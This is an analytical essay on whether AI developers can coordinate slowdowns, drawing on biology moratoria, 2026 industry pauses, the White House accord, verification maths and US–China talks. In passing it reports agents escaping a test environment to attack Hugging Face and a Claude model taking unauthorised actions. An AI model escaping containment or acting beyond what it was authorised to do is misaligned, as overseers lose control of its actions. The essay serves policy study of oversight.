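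That works only for the part of the −3 that comes from the rival's poor safety. Joint assessments could test Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would take greater alignment risks. Even if the assessments proved him wrong, he could still fear that China would use a safe system to dominate democracies, and China's government could fear the same of the United States. To hold back, each side would need proof that the other had stopped, or a believable promise about what the winner would do with its power.

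## Can a shared rule hold back every capable actor?

Rivals who would prefer to stop need a rule that covers everyone and a way to tell whether the others are following it. Biologists have tried this more often than AI developers have, with mixed results.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off.

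By 1974 the technique had become simple enough for any good molecular biology laboratory, so Berg's own restraint could do little to prevent risky experiments. That July he and ten other American scientists, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had met and worked out something better. About 140 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976.

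No one is known to have broken the pause, but it lasted only seven months, and anyone who broke it would have had trouble publishing the result. The guidelines came under more strain once researchers were competing for a valuable result. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to copy the gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet approved. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved one. By then Boyer had co-founded Genentech to sell products made with the technique.

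A much worse failure was beyond the scientists' control. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme behind a civilian front, which used genetic engineering to make germs that antibiotics could not kill. Western governments understood its scale only after one of its institute directors defected in 1989. Sharpe lists the treaty as an example of successful restraint, but it probably should not count as one.

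The NIH relaxed its guidelines as experiments continued without causing harm. The pause is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop together for a while, but it is no evidence that stopping averted a disaster.

### Heritable genome editing

Editing the DNA of an embryo changes the resulting person and, potentially, all their descendants. After 2012, a tool called CRISPR made such editing cheap enough for a fertility clinic with one competent molecular biologist. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists understood the risks better and society broadly agreed. Many countries already had laws against it, but China had guidelines from 2003 that carried no serious penalties.

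In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing the sperm. Several scientists abroad knew of the plan beforehand. Some advised He against it, but none spoke out publicly. A third child from the experiment was born in 2019. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan.

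Few real events fit the unilateralist's curse as well as this case. He Jiankui said he wanted to help families like this one, but he overestimated the benefit, and everyone else who could have done the same thing had held back.

Punishment came too late to protect the three children, who will carry the edits for life, but it may have deterred imitators. China made such editing a crime in 2021. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos too, and Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing and none that expressly permitted it.

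By the start of 2026, nobody had announced the birth of another gene-edited baby. The rule still rested on separate national laws rather than a treaty, and commercial interest was growing. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that investors including Sam Altman were backing Preventive, a San Francisco start-up with $30 million to research embryo editing. The company said it would not go ahead unless it could show the method was safe, so the people who want to proceed would partly decide whether it is safe.

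### Mirror bacteria

Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to do so unless strong new evidence showed the bacteria to be safe.

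Nobody has broken this rule, but nobody could have, since the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. The case is interesting because some of the people most likely to build one were among the first to object. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. AI developers' judgment of whether to build AI is biased because they are people who chose to build it. The mirror-cell researchers also chose their field, but they objected before they had products, investors or much of a career to lose.

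The scientists also gave up little, because they left alone research on mirror-image molecules. These could make long-lasting drugs, since the body is slow to break them down. The scientists still disagree about how early to stop work that could lead to a living mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would help make these drugs but would also be a large step towards such a cell.

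### How AI differs

| | Profit from going ahead | Military value | How easily outsiders can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Small until companies formed around it | High, for a secret weapons programme | Hard in a secret laboratory, easy when scientists publish |
| Heritable genome editing | Some, from would-be parents | Almost none | Hard before the birth |
| Mirror bacteria | Little beyond what mirror molecules offer | Low, since they could kill the attacker's own people | Fairly easy while few laboratories have the skills |
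| Frontier AI | OpenAI and Anthropic have revenue of about $105 billion a year | High | Easy for the largest data centres, hard for the work inside them |

Of these cases, AI offers the strongest profit motive for breaking a shared rule, and a military motive about as strong as any. Violations would be easier to detect, because a frontier developer needs enormous buildings full of chips, whereas He Jiankui needed only a clinic to create gene-edited babies. The closest precedent may be Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, because the government thought the technology would decide wars and was able to hide its work.

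These cases may also be a biased sample. Famous examples of restraint are the easiest to find, and a moratorium becomes famous partly by working. The 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause had thousands of signatures, but it rarely appears in lists of such examples because the laboratories carried on. A rule would also look more effective than it was if someone broke it in secret. The sample could understate restraint as well, because it leaves out any dangerous technology that everyone quietly declined to develop. Finally, all three examples come from biology, where a few public funders pay for much of the work and scientists build careers on publishing it.

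### Amodei's three steps

In the summer of 2026, the leading AI developers paused training, but one at a time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the first such pause in OpenAI's history. The company had judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its own safety framework required it to stop. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions.

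*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a way to coordinate such pauses among developers. Under this proposal, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops the relevant work and notifies the others, who stop related work too. They all resume only after taking adequate precautions and meeting agreed safety thresholds. No such system existed in 2026, so a developer that stopped work after finding a danger in its own model did so alone.

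Amodei's September essay was an attempt to change this. He called for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Two things had convinced him. AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the website Hugging Face, which developers use to share models. Amodei proposed three steps:

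- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this, he noted, is "legally challenging" and would need government support.
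- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

He thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He believed that with today's models to study, even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland disagrees. He thinks the safety problem is hard enough to require many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows.

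Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right," according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and Altman said he would commit to similar outside oversight. President Trump was less receptive. He said the government "could put guardrails" on AI but blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things he said would not happen.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He opposed a system of government approval and wanted the companies held accountable through product liability, under which they pay for the harm their products do. In an interview covered in 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, he called the frontier market a duopoly of the two companies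 and suspected both of using safety to bargain for exemptions from competition law and liability.

Sacks was right that no law made either company hurry. But a developer that is free to slow down may still have a reason not to if it expects a rival to build something worse, and his reply doesn't address that reason. His description of the market, however, makes coordination look easier than the companies suggest, because if only two developers matter, each has to trust only one other.

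### The White House accord

The administration responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed on 29 September. Trump compared the single-page accord to a constitution, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he called it "morally binding". The accord has four layers of controls and auditing, with outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and it refers vaguely to future laws. Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei, who signed it, called it "a start".

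The companies promised to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep those systems from hacking into others, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They did not promise to slow down, though a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month had found that 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good.

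The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

| What each company will do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Create an in-house team to oversee the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
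| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline, and the pledges remain voluntary. Each company also hires its own auditor and adopts its own internal standards, so the accord could produce six different rules, and the most optimistic company could still have the loosest one.

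Five of the eleven frontier developers signed the December commitments; the six that didn't are all Chinese. Nvidia's signature may prove the most useful, because a chip supplier could refuse to sell to developers who broke an agreement, though the commitments don't include such a refusal.

### Talks with China

When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September, the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Axios reported that they would also open a regular dialogue on AI. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. In the Chinese account, AI should always stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision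 made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

A hotline can stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't reveal whether the other side is training a more powerful model. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, goes much further in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes that the United States and China pause frontier research together while they build safeguards. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and argued that people can enjoy the benefits of AI only if they avoid the risks.

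### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal for limits on superintelligence. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build it than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same. This was a change, at least in words, from 2023, when they had argued that stopping superintelligence was so difficult that the task was to get it right.

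Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the two principles. Under the first, limits on AI's capability relative to people's would loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Under the second, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

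A common rule needs a common measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower scores. Anyone with access to the model can calculate its perplexity in an afternoon, but companies would have to agree on the text and on how to divide it into words. The score may also miss abilities gained after pretraining, and it was after pretraining that Kaplan's three versions of Claude Sonnet came to differ.

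The larger gaps are in the rule itself, since the proposal has no figure for the first limit, no inspector and no penalty. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh on a proposal meant to start a discussion, but for now a company could endorse it without changing anything it does.

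Two positions in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* are also in tension. Altman and Brockman praise competition for driving progress and preventing any one group from gaining too much power, but they also want shared rules so that careful laboratories don't fall behind. OpenAI had just paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and it says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

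### What a six-week delay achieves

In the most concrete act of restraint that autumn, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment work, and was ready to wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. After training each model that advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable ones.

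Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they thought their model slightly understated the effect.

Both can be right, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI would arrive. Lifland counts forty-two days of waiting as two or three days of delay because the estimate assumes that only the training run waits. Anthropic's researchers keep working on better methods in the meantime, so a run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November.

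The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if Anthropic really abstained. In the model of repeated reviews, a twentieth actor who dropped out for good also delayed a launch by only about two days, but that was because nineteen others remained. In this estimate, the delay is short because Anthropic itself makes up most of the lost time. To estimate the effect of abstention, Lifland would have to model Anthropic stopping its research altogether while its rivals carried on.

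Persuading every company to copy this particular delay would therefore not achieve much. No company would fall behind its competitors by delaying, but research would continue everywhere, and dangerous capabilities might arrive only days later than they otherwise would.

The 14-day wait does more, because it slows the process by which each model helps build the next. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that requirement began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which is a generous assumption, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half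 to five months. Lifland stresses that all these figures are very uncertain.

Such steps also have to be weighed against how fast the company is moving. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. At that rate, a company that stopped completely for six weeks and then worked for six would make as much progress as it did in twelve weeks the year before.

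Delay has other uses, though. If Anthropic's weights become harder to steal, fewer people will be able to build on its models. A company that has practised waiting will also find it easier to wait again.

### Which remedy each measure offers

Actors who make honest misjudgments need shared evidence, while rivals need a common rule, usually with enforcement. The table shows how much of each the autumn 2026 proposals contain.

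| Measure | Shared evidence | Common rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Outsiders see models and training | None | None |
| White House accord | Each company's own auditor | Each company adopts its own standards | "Morally binding" |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Public announcements | Covers one company | None |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Perplexity scores | Thresholds without figures | None |
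| US–China hotline | Reports of incidents | None | None |
| Amodei's proposed law | Mandatory tests and evaluators | Waiting periods and capability thresholds | Government can block training and release |

Most of the progress was in sharing evidence, which helps against honest mistakes only if developers act on what they learn. An embedded evaluator who finds a danger can report it but has no power to stop anything. Shared evidence also lets rivals see what the others are doing, which is why Amodei calls evaluators the key to verifying any agreement.

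Only his proposed law has all three, and it was still an outline in December. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and again before releasing it. States could set stricter rules than the federal ones, and a company that complied could still be liable for harm.

Sacks would rely on liability alone. Liability is a form of enforcement, and new European rules make producers strictly liable for defective products, including software, from 9 December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but insufficient because it does not give companies the right incentives. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, so it has little financial reason to treat a disaster that would bankrupt it differently from one a thousand times worse.

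### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example. Good intentions may not protect them. An American engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

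The companies have used this to ask for an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call that request a ruse, and Sacks, whose politics are very different, distrusts it for much the same reason. An agreement to slow down could easily turn into one to keep prices high or newcomers out.

Competition law is a real obstacle to a joint slowdown, but a smaller one than it first appears. Each company may slow down on its own, even after seeing a rival do so, because the law punishes agreements, not imitation. Sharing information about a dangerous flaw is also very different from sharing release schedules. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and the Defense Production Act protects certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors, as it did for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. If Congress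 required the slowdown, the companies would not need an agreement. Competition law therefore gives companies a good reason to want the government involved, and it is no reason for the government to stay out.

### Verification

How much inspection a rule needs depends on the temptation to break it. Suppose a company would gain G by cheating successfully and lose L if inspectors caught it, and they catch it with probability d. It has no reason to cheat when

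d > G / (G + L)

To deter cheating, inspectors must catch more than half of all cheats if the gain from cheating equals the penalty, and more than 91% if the gain is ten times the penalty. Under a voluntary accord the penalty is little more than embarrassment, so even very good inspectors might not deter a company that expected to win the race by cheating.

The formula also applies only if someone can still impose the penalty. He Jiankui went to prison after the twins were born. If a company or state built a superintelligence that escaped control or gave its builder overwhelming power, no court could punish the builder afterward, so inspectors would have to find the breach before the system was finished.

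Some rules are much easier to check than others. A delay in a huge training run should be visible in how a data centre uses its chips. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a company could submit a weaker model and hide its best one. Enforcing a 14-day wait requires knowing what hundreds of researchers are doing with a model, which would be hard without evaluators working in the same building.

The most far-reaching proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts dangerous advances while people keep using today's safer applications. Because the members would not trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were being used. The agreement would also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made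 cheating easier to hide. This ban is the most intrusive part, because researchers can have ideas anywhere and inspectors can't count ideas as they can chips.

### Companies that set their own pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects to the people writing the rules. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but finds that every part of the September plan happens to suit Anthropic, which would be asking rivals to adopt what it already does. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes a similar coincidence in June, when Anthropic called for a slowdown days after reportedly filing for its share offering.

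Karpf is most persuasive on embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Without that requirement, Karpf expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while depending on Enron for fees. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, has their skills and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's backers raise evaluators' pay to match the staff's, the evaluators are no longer independent. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR, the group Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take away.

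A legal mandate would not solve the problem of pay, since bank supervisors have one and still earn less than bankers and sometimes go to work for them. But it would prevent the company from making the evaluators leave.

Amodei had already asked governments in September to impose evaluators on other companies, and in November he proposed a law that could block his own models. The charge that he simply wants the industry to regulate itself is therefore wrong, but Karpf's more general point that companies should not design the rules that bind them still applies. People who chose to found AI companies may think a threshold is prudent when people who have the same evidence but chose other careers would think it reckless.

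### Holdouts

Even a well-designed American law would leave some capable actors unrestricted. In the model, if all eleven frontier developers act on any positive estimate, the chance that at least one starts a project with V* = −1 is 85.0%. If a law makes the five American companies wait for an estimate above 1 while the six Chinese developers carry on as before, the chance falls to 68.4%. If the American companies stop entirely, it falls only to 64.5%. If all eleven developers wait for an estimate above 1, it falls to 22.4%.

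These figures are based on all eleven being equally able to go ahead, which makes them too pessimistic about a slowdown in the short run. Amodei estimates that the American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Until the followers catch up, a rule for the leaders covers everyone who can take the next step, and export controls might lengthen that period. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra work could make the risks very small, so on his view a rule for the democracies might be nearly enough. Lifland thinks the work will take many years and sees no way to do it without China.

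How to get a holdout to comply depends on why it is holding out. He Jiankui thought his project was good, and better advice or an earlier warning to the authorities might have stopped him. A Chinese developer that fears an American victory needs proof that the Americans have stopped. A government that wants the weapon for its own sake, as the Soviet Union did, would sign the agreement and cheat, and only inspectors with access to its laboratories would find out. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement with this kind of government in mind. They thought it could work technically but conceded that the political will did not yet exist.
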